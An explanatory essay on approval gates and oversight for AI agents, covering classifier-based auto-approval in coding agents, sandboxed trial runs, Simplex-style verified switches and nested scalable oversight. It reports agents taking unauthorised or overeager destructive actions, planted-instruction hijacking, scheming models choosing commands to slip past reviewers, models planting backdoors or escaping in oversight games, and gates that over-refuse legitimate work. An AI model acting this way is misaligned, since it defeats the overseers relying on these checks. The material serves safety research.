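Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode on their tasks that hide destructive code inside ordinary tools. The hidden code caused harm in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier's model, so the result is evidence about auto mode's design more than about the product Anthropic runs.

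Their own system, Caper, lets the command run before deciding whether to allow it.

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, a closed-off environment with no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses the record into a report of at most eight kilobytes.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

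Each dangerous task has a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The next table shows how the same approving model performed when given different information.

| Information given to the approver | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
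| The same, plus the effects Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver couldn't see a command's effects, it prevented harm mainly by refusing dangerous commands and their harmless twins alike. Predicting the effects made it safer but no better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Observing the effects nearly eliminated needless refusals. The approver did even better when it saw the command and its observed effects without the conversation. Harm then occurred in 1.0% of tasks, and the approver blocked no harmless twins. The conversation seems to have distracted the approver in these tasks, much as Anthropic found with longer transcripts.

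Observed effects don't make up for an approver's poor judgement, however. When Wu and colleagues gave them to a weaker approver, the share of twins it blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Caper also can't reverse effects outside the container, such as a sent email, so its trial run has no network access. It therefore suits a command that deletes files better than one meant to change a remote database.

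### Refusals that are not judgements

A gate can appear safe because it is broken. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers respond to authorisation or just to the type of action. Each of its 50 scenarios places the same operation in four contexts, two in which the policy permits it and two in which it doesn't. For example, an assistant may issue a refund while it has delegated authority but not after a manager withdraws that authority. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186.

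A reviewer that always approved or always refused would be right in half the contexts. Two of the eight reviewers were correct on all 160 test cases. Qwen3Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, because a refund isn't harmful content even when nobody has authorised it.

One small model allowed none of the 80 forbidden operations when it had to explain its decision in a set format. But it correctly refused only 22 of them, and the other 58 were stopped only because the software couldn't read the model's reply. It also completed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When Jing and colleagues forced its replies into a readable format, it still allowed no forbidden operations but completed 71 permitted ones, an improvement that a count of blocked forbidden operations would not show.

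Auto mode also refuses an action when the server that reviews it returns no verdict. This is a sensible default, but a developer who counts these refusals as dangerous actions caught will overrate the classifier.

Jing and colleagues also tested adding a second reviewer on 1,215 access requests, using the decisions of the software that enforces the policy as the correct answers. The best single model wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model to agree removed the wrong approval but blocked another 171 legitimate requests. The second reviewer made the system worse unless one wrong approval does more damage than 171 needless refusals.

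### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a fixed boundary. By default, it runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands without network access. It must ask for approval to do anything else, and since April 2026 a second agent can answer in the user's place.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

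OpenAI's reviewer has access to more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's product documentation, the reviewer normally reads the agent's visible messages and tool output, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It could therefore check where a job number came from, but hostile text in a file can reach it too. It doesn't have access to the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. A user can approve one exact action for one retry, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

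The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. If it did equally well on real ones, and if all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct, about eight of the 720 requests were dangerous and it missed fewer than one. The first assumption is doubtful because Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions but 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, although the two sets also covered different kinds of harm.

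OpenAI's measure of convenience has a different weakness. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it seldom blocks what users would allow. But users may have been wrong to approve some of those requests.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned gives unusually direct evidence that OpenAI's reviewer helps. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, made 720 attempts to hijack each agent with planted instructions. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. Against the three Claude models, 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off and none succeeded in auto mode. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the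 results.

### Actions that never reach the arbiter

The share of dangerous actions that an arbiter stops is the share that reach it multiplied by the share of those that it catches. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, 64% of the unauthorised actions reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier could have stopped no more than 64%. The actual classifier blocked 30% of those that reached it, so auto mode stopped 19% of all unauthorised actions.

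Someone must therefore check both the arbiter and the rules that decide what it reviews. Both products let the agent edit files inside the project without review, although auto mode now makes exceptions for certain protected files. Codex's sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but the agent could still ruin a day's unsaved work inside it. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tasks would never have reached the reviewer.

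Fixed rules can also make the system safer by taking some decisions away from the arbiter. By default, when Claude Code recognises a command to delete the user's whole home folder, it doesn't let the classifier decide whether to approve it. The user's own permission rules can't approve it either. A fixed rule like this is much easier to inspect than a trained model, and engineers can even prove that some simple switches work. But a fixed rule covers only the commands its designers thought of.

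Users create the largest gap in coverage when they switch the arbiter off. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled. If those sessions contained a quarter of all dangerous actions, a perfect classifier in every other session would have caught only 75% of them.

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that testers had misled it into approving commands. They also warn that it does not defend against scheming, in which a model hides its intentions to pursue a goal of its own. Researchers tested people and classifiers with commands they had planted and could recognise as dangerous, whereas a scheming model would choose its own commands.

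## The Simplex architecture: a verified switch instead of a learned one

In the Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, the arbiter is a short fixed calculation instead of a trained model, so engineers can prove what it does. The design's guarantee covers every possible command, including those a hostile controller would choose.

The capable model is an "advanced controller", such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. Nobody has verified it, but it has control by default. The fallback is a "baseline controller" that does something simple, such as braking. Before each command takes effect, the switch checks whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. If it couldn't, the switch immediately gives the fallback control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) treats Simplex as one branch of run-time assurance,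 a family of methods that check and correct a controller's commands while the system runs.

Testing would be a slow way to get the same assurance. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens less than once in a billion flight hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a controller is this reliable, engineers would have to fly it for about three billion hours without a failure. They would have to start again after every software update, whereas a proof about the switch stays valid when the advanced controller changes.

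### The recoverable set

The switch must check more than whether the vehicle is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The switch therefore uses a stricter test. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback, taking over now, would keep the system out of harm permanently. It has two useful properties:

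- No state in the set is itself harmful.
- If the fallback acts in a recoverable state, the next state is also recoverable.

At each step, the switch predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The proof of safety takes three lines:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. Suppose it is in a recoverable state at some later step. If the switch accepts the proposed command, the next state is recoverable because the switch has just checked it. If the switch refuses, the fallback acts, and the next state is recoverable by the second property.
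3. The system is therefore in a recoverable state at every step, and by the first property it never comes to harm.

The argument requires no assumptions about the advanced controller, so it holds even if the controller is a badly trained network, pursues the wrong goal, or has learned how the switch works and searches for a flaw in it.

### A car approaching a wall

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, it needs 400/10 = 40 metres.

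A switch that waited until the car was 40 metres from the wall would act too late, because it decides only every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the car is 40.1 metres away, so the switch leaves the advanced controller in charge, and that controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for one step. The car covers about 2 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s, so it needs 41.2 metres to stop and has only 38.1. Even with full braking from then on, it would hit the wall at 5.6 m/s.

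The switch must therefore add the distance covered during the next step to the braking distance needed after that step. The table shows this total for three possible commands at 20 m/s.

| Proposed command | Distance covered in 0.1 s | Braking distance afterwards | Distance from the wall needed to allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 2.0 m | 41.2 m | 43.2 m |
| Hold the speed | 2.0 m | 40.0 m | 42.0 m |
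| Brake at 5 m/s² | 2.0 m | 38.0 m | 40.0 m |

At 42.5 metres, the switch would let the car hold its speed but not accelerate. If the car can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², the switch never needs to intervene beyond 43.2 metres at this speed. A simpler switch could ignore the proposed command and always take over at that distance, but it would sometimes intervene needlessly.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

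The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects pilots from flying into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

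The unverified controller here is a human pilot. The fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level, then pulls up at 5 g. The switch repeatedly simulates the path the aircraft would follow if this manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path enters that buffer, the switch starts the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground. The computer can test one state at a time by simulating the fallback from it, so nobody had to write down the whole recoverable set in advance.

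The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Taking control needlessly could therefore leave the pilot with no protection, just as Claude Code's permission requests led some users to disable every check.

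To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a 1.5-second limit. A recovery that starts with less time than that to spare doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have reacted. The student's aircraft was falling fast enough to drop at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

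The requirements also list conditions in which Auto GCAS must not act, including landing, aerial refuelling, flying too slowly and the failure of a supporting sensor. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Each of these exceptions has a good reason, but the proof of safety doesn't apply while any of them is in force.

### An unverified fallback

Verifying the fallback is hard for anything more complicated than a car that brakes. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the fallback's plan each time instead of verifying the fallback once. At every step:

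1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends it into a plan, which starts with that command and ends somewhere the system can safely stay. A car might pull over and stop, while aircraft might fly in circles that don't cross.
3. The switch simulates the plan. If every state along it is safe, the switch stores it in place of the old plan.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

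In the car example, the plan might be to accelerate for one step and then brake for 41. If the switch rejects the next proposal, or the simulation takes too long, the car carries out the braking commands it has already stored. The proof is again short, and it holds even if both controllers are neural networks that nobody understands. The system starts with a safe plan, the switch replaces it only with another safe plan, and after the car carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe.

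Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated groups of F-16s that had to cross a circle while controlled by imperfect neural networks. Two aircraft collided when the networks had sole control, but with the switch added, 15 aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

A switch that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about usefulness. The advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the switch accepts every safe plan. The last two conditions are hard to meet. If the fallback misses some safe plans, the switch sometimes withholds control from the advanced controller unnecessarily, but this never causes a collision.

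### Retraining the controller behind the switch

In the original Simplex design, the fallback took over permanently after one bad command from the advanced controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the advanced controller, a neural network, regain control. While the fallback is in charge, the network keeps proposing commands that have no effect, and a training program penalises those that would have led to an unrecoverable state. The switch and the fallback don't change, so retraining the network doesn't affect the safety proof.

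The main test used a small simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needed 0.2 metres to stop, and the designers added a margin of 0.21 metres. At that speed, the fallback took over if the next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The network got control back only once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which stopped control from passing rapidly back and forth.

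The fallback stepped in during 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865.

The penalty was essential. In a separate pendulum-balancing task, some networks were trained on safe commands that replaced their unrecoverable ones. When tested without the switch, these networks produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. Networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands produced none. A controller that appears safe with a switch may therefore depend on it entirely.

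Another test involved an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback can only turn off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin already in the body. The switch must therefore refuse an excessive dose before the pump delivers it, even if the patient's blood sugar is still normal.

### Fixed gates for AI agents

In 2026, several groups tried to give AI agents a gate with the same kind of guarantee. The simplest such gate checks permissions. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, have the agent choose from a finite list of action types and fill in predefined fields. An ordinary program then allows or denies the action by fixed rules. They state a theorem that no output of the language model, however persuasive, can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the program denies. This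 follows almost directly from the design, as long as the program has no bugs and every action passes through it.

A fixed layer can also run after a learned one. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) analyses systems in which a trained classifier rules on requests to read or change records. A fixed "shield" runs last and refuses anything on a written deny list. Even an attacker who completely controls the classifier can't obtain a forbidden item, because nothing after the shield can reverse its refusal. For requests not on the list, the shield passes on the classifier's decision, so wrong approvals there are just as common as they would be without it.

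When an action has physical limits, a gate can calculate whether the action would break them. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tasks such as charging a household battery. An AI model proposes several steps at once. A verifier simulates them and stops at the first that breaks a limit, and the system carries out the longest safe sequence of steps that isn't too expensive. If there is none, it falls back on a slow but trusted solver.

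One language model broke the limits in 98% of episodes when its proposals were used unchecked, and in none when the verifier checked them. The result was the same with an adversary that knew exactly how the system worked. The verifier rejected its proposals at every step, so the system relied entirely on the solver and lost only speed. With a cooperative model, the system scheduled power stations 2.96 times as fast as the solver alone, at a 2.1% higher cost.

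Zhou and colleagues use a learned score to judge whether a stretch is too expensive, but they show that such a score can't also decide whether the stretch is safe. Suppose an action needs a safety score of at least 0.80 and the learned estimate can be off by 0.05. An action with a true score of 0.78 may then get 0.82 and pass, which lets a violation through, whereas an error in the cost estimate only wastes money.

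*Soteria* (2026) applies the idea of recoverability to agents that use software tools. Refusing an action halfway through a task may leave things in a state that nobody can repair, so the system checks the whole plan before the first action. In tests, this raised the task completion rate by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative. Recoverability is not always guaranteed, because if no plan passes every check within a set number of attempts, the system goes ahead with the one that came closest, while still checking actions as they happen.

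### Why a low error rate is not a substitute

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that a gate that wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals is much worse than an exact one when the agent can try again. If the gate's errors on different proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 proposals, it is 92%. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Claude Code stops after three refusals in a row, but if its classifier's 17% miss rate applied independently to three different dangerous commands, at least one would get through 43% of the time.

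Wan and colleagues prove that the right quantity to limit is the chance that the gate would admit any bad action at all in the current situation. If that chance is 1%, even a proposer that exploits every weakness of the gate can get a bad action through at most 1% of the time. The basic Simplex switch meets this standard because its calculation is exact for every command, as long as it is given the true state.

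A gate often doesn't know the true state. Wan and colleagues also prove a limit for two situations that call for different decisions but look similar to the gate:

miss rate + false-block rate + δ ≥ 1

Here the miss rate is the chance that the gate admits a bad action in the dangerous situation, and the false-block rate is the chance that it fails to allow the right action in the harmless one. δ measures how well the available information separates the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the gate can always tell them apart. The two workspaces with the same `make clean` command have δ = 0 for a gate that reads only the command. If that gate approves the harmless clean-up 95% of the time, it must approve the destructive one at least 95% of the time. No proof or extra training can change this, but a gate that reads the Makefile has a larger δ.

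### Which rules a gate can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which rules a gate can enforce perfectly, without ever allowing a violation or blocking an agent that is following the rules. The gate must decide before each action and can't undo one afterwards. Ray proves that it can perfectly enforce exactly those rules whose violations it can recognise at the moment they would happen, from past actions and facts it can look up.

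A daily limit on payments to each recipient qualifies, because the gate can keep a running total. So does a rule that the agent must send nothing after the user withdraws access. A rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation doesn't qualify, because the gate has to decide on the payment before it can check whether a confirmation follows. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that would have complied.

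Many important rules depend on facts that no program can look up. For example, a rule might ban emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can check the list exactly, but a trained judge has to decide whether the email contains personal information. Even if the gate's code is verified, its decision is only as reliable as the judge's answer, so the fixed arbiter still depends on input from a learned one.

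For such rules, Ray shows that a judge's information fixes the best available trade-off between misses and false blocks, however cleverly that information is combined. Conformal calibration can still limit the misses, but sometimes only by blocking everything. Ray used 23 AI judges to score 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions, setting thresholds on half of the data at a time. With a 5% limit on misses, every judge had to block everything, because half of 35 is fewer than the 19 harmful examples that a 5% limit requires. At a 10% limit, one of the better judges missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

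### What the proof takes for granted

The Simplex proof needs a model of the world, a safe fallback and a written definition of harm. For a car approaching a wall, the model is one equation, the fallback is the brake, and harm means touching the wall.

Even there, the model can be wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 m/s every second. The switch takes over 43.2 metres from the wall, as the proof requires, and the car hits the wall at 7.4 m/s. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst braking they expect. The switch then takes over at 53.5 metres, so it interrupts the advanced controller more often on dry roads. It still fails on ice if the engineers didn't account for ice.

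An agent that runs commands on a computer has no such equation. To predict whether a command is recoverable, the switch would need a model of every program the command might start. Caper avoids this prediction by first running the command in a disposable copy of the workspace, but this works only for effects that stay inside the copy. Robots and vehicles that rely on large pretrained models have a related problem. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, put a Simplex switch at the base of their proposed safety design, but they note that what sensors record often doesn't fully match the concepts a checker uses. For example, if the vision system labels a pedestrian as a signpost, a switch verified to protect pedestrians can't protect that person.

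The obvious fallback for a software agent is to do nothing, which works if the agent was about to delete a file but not if it has switched off a company's old database and is halfway through filling the new one. A true Simplex switch would have blocked the first step unless it already had a checked plan for finishing the job or reversing it. Zhou and colleagues assume that a safe repair is always available, which is reasonable for a battery with a trusted solver but not for every agent task.

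People working on agents mostly acknowledge these gaps. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) says that whether such methods transfer to language-model agents is an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice in industrial plants, borrows the separation between proposer and checker but states that it doesn't inherit the formal guarantee. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that these agents need more than one layer of enforcement, and it bounds the probability of a violation instead of proving that none can occur.

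The definition of harm may be the hardest of the three to supply. Bhattarai and Vu concede that their gate prevents only unauthorised actions, so a user authorised to send emails can still send harmful ones. Even unauthorised actions can be hard to define in advance, as the episode of the three virtual machines showed.

### An audit of hand-written rules

Verifying a gate shows that it applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are right. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured how often people and AI models get such rules wrong. They used five public access-control policies, each with a plain-English description and a formal set of rules that decides every request. One of the two researchers wrote a deny list from the English descriptions, and three Claude models did the same without seeing the formal rules. A program then compared every clause with every possible request, up to 794,250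 per policy.

The table covers clauses from sentences that explicitly state a restriction, such as "only members of this group may do that". The last two columns show how many legitimate requests each writer's complete list would have refused under two of the policies, one for a document system and one for managing a workforce.

| Writer | Clauses that forbid something the policy allows | Legitimate requests refused, documents | Legitimate requests refused, workforce |
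|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 (70%) | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 (50%) | 16% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 (58%) | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 (66%) | 70% | 78% |

Most of the errors occurred because writers translated one rule without accounting for what other rules permit. One sentence in the document policy reads, "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices." Every writer turned it into a ban on everyone else, but another rule lets auditors at the same bank read invoices. The word "only" applied to one part of the policy, while the formal rules allow a request if any rule permits it. Another rule permitted 97% of the legitimate requests that faulty clauses would have blocked. For fifteen sentences, every writer who attempted a translation produced a faulty clause, so asking a second writer would not have exposed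 those errors.

A shield with a faulty clause still satisfies its proof, and its refusals look like those of a cautious classifier. Random testing can also miss the fault. If a clause wrongly covers 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a test of 1,000 random requests will miss all 400 about half the time. The exhaustive check took a fraction of a second and removed every clause that blocked a legitimate request.

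Of the 113 clauses that the Claude models wrote, 12 had the opposite fault of matching no possible request, so they did nothing. One restricted "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. Such a clause passes any check for excessive refusals, so Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also require each clause to match at least one request. That is easy to check when a program can list every request, but not in general. Ray proves that for rule languages with two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a rule will ever apply. A program can determine this for simpler rules, such as spending limits and withdrawn permissions.

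Only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions, so these figures are not a general error rate for written rules. The audit was also unusually easy because a complete formal policy already existed to check the clauses against. Nobody has such a policy for everything a coding agent might do. If one existed, a program could look up each action, and there would be little need for a learned arbiter.

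Even after the check, the deny lists were far from complete. In the document system, the clauses that passed covered at most 3% of the forbidden requests. The shield would have stopped those requests whatever the classifier decided, but only the classifier could have stopped about 550,000 others.

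## Chains of overseers: when a trained model checks a trained model

When no written rule settles a case, a developer can have a second trained model check the first. The checker also needs checking, so the developer could try starting with a model that people understand well and having it oversee a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, the developer trusts it to oversee the next, and so on up to a model that nobody could check directly. Researchers call this nested scalable oversight. At each level, the overseer is the arbiter and the model above it is the capable model.

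### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such oversight would work. They treat each level as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, a usually stronger model that tries to get something past the Guard. Every model gets two Elo ratings per game, like a chess player's, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

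1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11.

The next step links skill at a game to general skill, for which they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena. Below some level of general skill, *g*₁, a model is hopeless at the game and small improvements don't help. Above a higher level, *g*₂, it already plays as well as it ever will. In between, its game rating rises in a straight line:

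game rating = *E*₁ + α · [ReLU(*g* − *g*₁) − ReLU(*g* − *g*₂)]

Here *g* is general skill, *E*₁ is the lowest game rating, α is the slope, and ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. With *E*₁ = 800, α = 0.5, *g*₁ = 1,000 and *g*₂ = 1,400, a model with a general rating of 1,200 has a game rating of 900, and no model has a game rating above 1,000. Engels and colleagues first tested this on a counting game with a known winning strategy, and the ratings roughly followed the three phases.

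Up to 14 language models then played four games that resemble oversight. The last column shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds, with the best number of levels, when the target model is 400 points above the first overseer in general skill.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Who gains more from general skill | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers who vote on whom to expel | Guard | 13.5% |
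| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Plant a hidden flaw in a working program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These percentages are rough. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so estimating results for a 400-point gap means extending the fitted lines beyond the observed data. The strongest player was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, so the score depends on one more unchecked judge.

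Backdoor Code has a different weakness. The Guard also wins if the Houdini fails to write a working backdoor, and stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger Houdini was no more likely to get it past the Guard. Some of the Guards' wins therefore came from Houdinis that couldn't code well enough, which would rarely happen with today's models.

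### How long a chain should be

A developer can try to oversee a much stronger model in one large step or several small ones. Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer, but each extra game adds another chance to fail. This tradeoff is simplest to calculate when both players' game ratings rise one point for each point of general skill.

1. Let *D* be the gap in general skill between the first overseer and the target model. With *n* equally spaced levels, each opponent is *D*/*n* points above its overseer.
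2. Let *A* be the overseer's head start, meaning its advantage in the game over an opponent with the same general skill. The opponent's game rating is then higher by *D*/*n* − *A*.
3. The overseer wins one level with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400)).
4. Every level must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is this probability raised to the power *n*.

The table applies the formula to a gap of 800 points.

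| Levels | No head start | Head start of 400 | Head start of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 23.0% | 85.4% |

With a head start of 400 points, four levels are best. Adding levels shrinks the gap at each one, but even with the gap near zero, a 400-point advantage would let the overseer win only 91% of the time. Each level also adds a chance of failure, and after the fourth, that added risk outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap. With no head start, the overseer never has better than even odds, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is then best.

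So a chain succeeds only if the task itself strongly favours the overseer. Small steps between levels can't make up for a task in which deceiving is easier than detecting deception. For a five-level chain to succeed 90% of the time, each level must succeed 97.9% of the time, which requires the overseer's game rating to be about 670 points above its opponent's.

The best chain length also depends on the slopes. In the three games where Guards gain more from general skill than Houdinis do, longer chains become worthwhile as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, two levels are best over a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, the Houdinis are so much stronger that one step is best again.

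The formula also treats the levels as independent games. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a mistake at one level could make mistakes at later levels more or less likely. A developer would also have to repeat the exercise for each new generation of models. If each repetition had the 88.3% chance of success in the table, the chance that all of them had succeeded would drop below one half by the sixth.

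### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

People would have to do the checking at the bottom of the chain, so it matters whether they can oversee a model that knows more than they do. In an encouraging 2022 result, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.52) than those who ended up wrong (5.60). Accuracy was highest when they sent none. This pattern fits a simple strategy of answering the question if one knows the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. It would be odd if careful cross-examination explained the success.

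The rule works well for a while. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of both those and the rest. If the person answers the 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, they get 30 + 49 = 79 right, compared with 70 for the model alone. The nine extra correct answers come from questions the person knew and the model got wrong. On the other 70 questions, the person accepts all 21 of the model's mistakes.

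If the person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right on a share *a* of those, the person adds *k*(1 − *a*) to the pair's score. As the model improves, *a* approaches 1 and the person's contribution approaches zero, but the pair's score keeps rising because the model's does. A good combined score is therefore weak evidence of oversight. A deceptive model could also give false answers only to questions the person can't answer.

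The evidence that people followed this rule is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. In Bowman's other task, people answered questions about a story too long to read in the time allowed. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on that task. They suggest that the rule was useless there because people had no answers of their own, so it can't explain the gains.

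Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few people know much about any of these, so the rule would seldom help. Every question had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of them correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four questions each. They were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The extended version of the paper, released earlier (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), shows that the model's original answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, so people would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers. On the question the model had originally got wrong, 72 of the 192 people answered correctly, including 20 cases in which the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer. But the overall score implies that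 people also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Compared with accepting every original answer, they gained about nine correct answers per 100 questions and lost about 13.

Half of these people had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, though this comparison was exploratory.

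The second experiment gave people more time and let them research online. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions, researching each for about 20 minutes after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

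Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many looked for something that contradicted it, found nothing, and took that as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The list of research points was also weak. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the points on it were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

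These experiments tested simple procedures with non-experts and models that are now old. Recchia and colleagues say the results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as multi-round debate. They recommend that future work use a stricter comparison, which requires a method to beat simply accepting the model's answers. Bowman's procedure did so on his questions, but a similar procedure did not on Recchia's questions.

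### What a second checker adds

If one checker isn't reliable enough, the obvious remedy is to add another. How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always fail on the same cases. When each checker misses a share *p* of dangerous actions,

share missed by both = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

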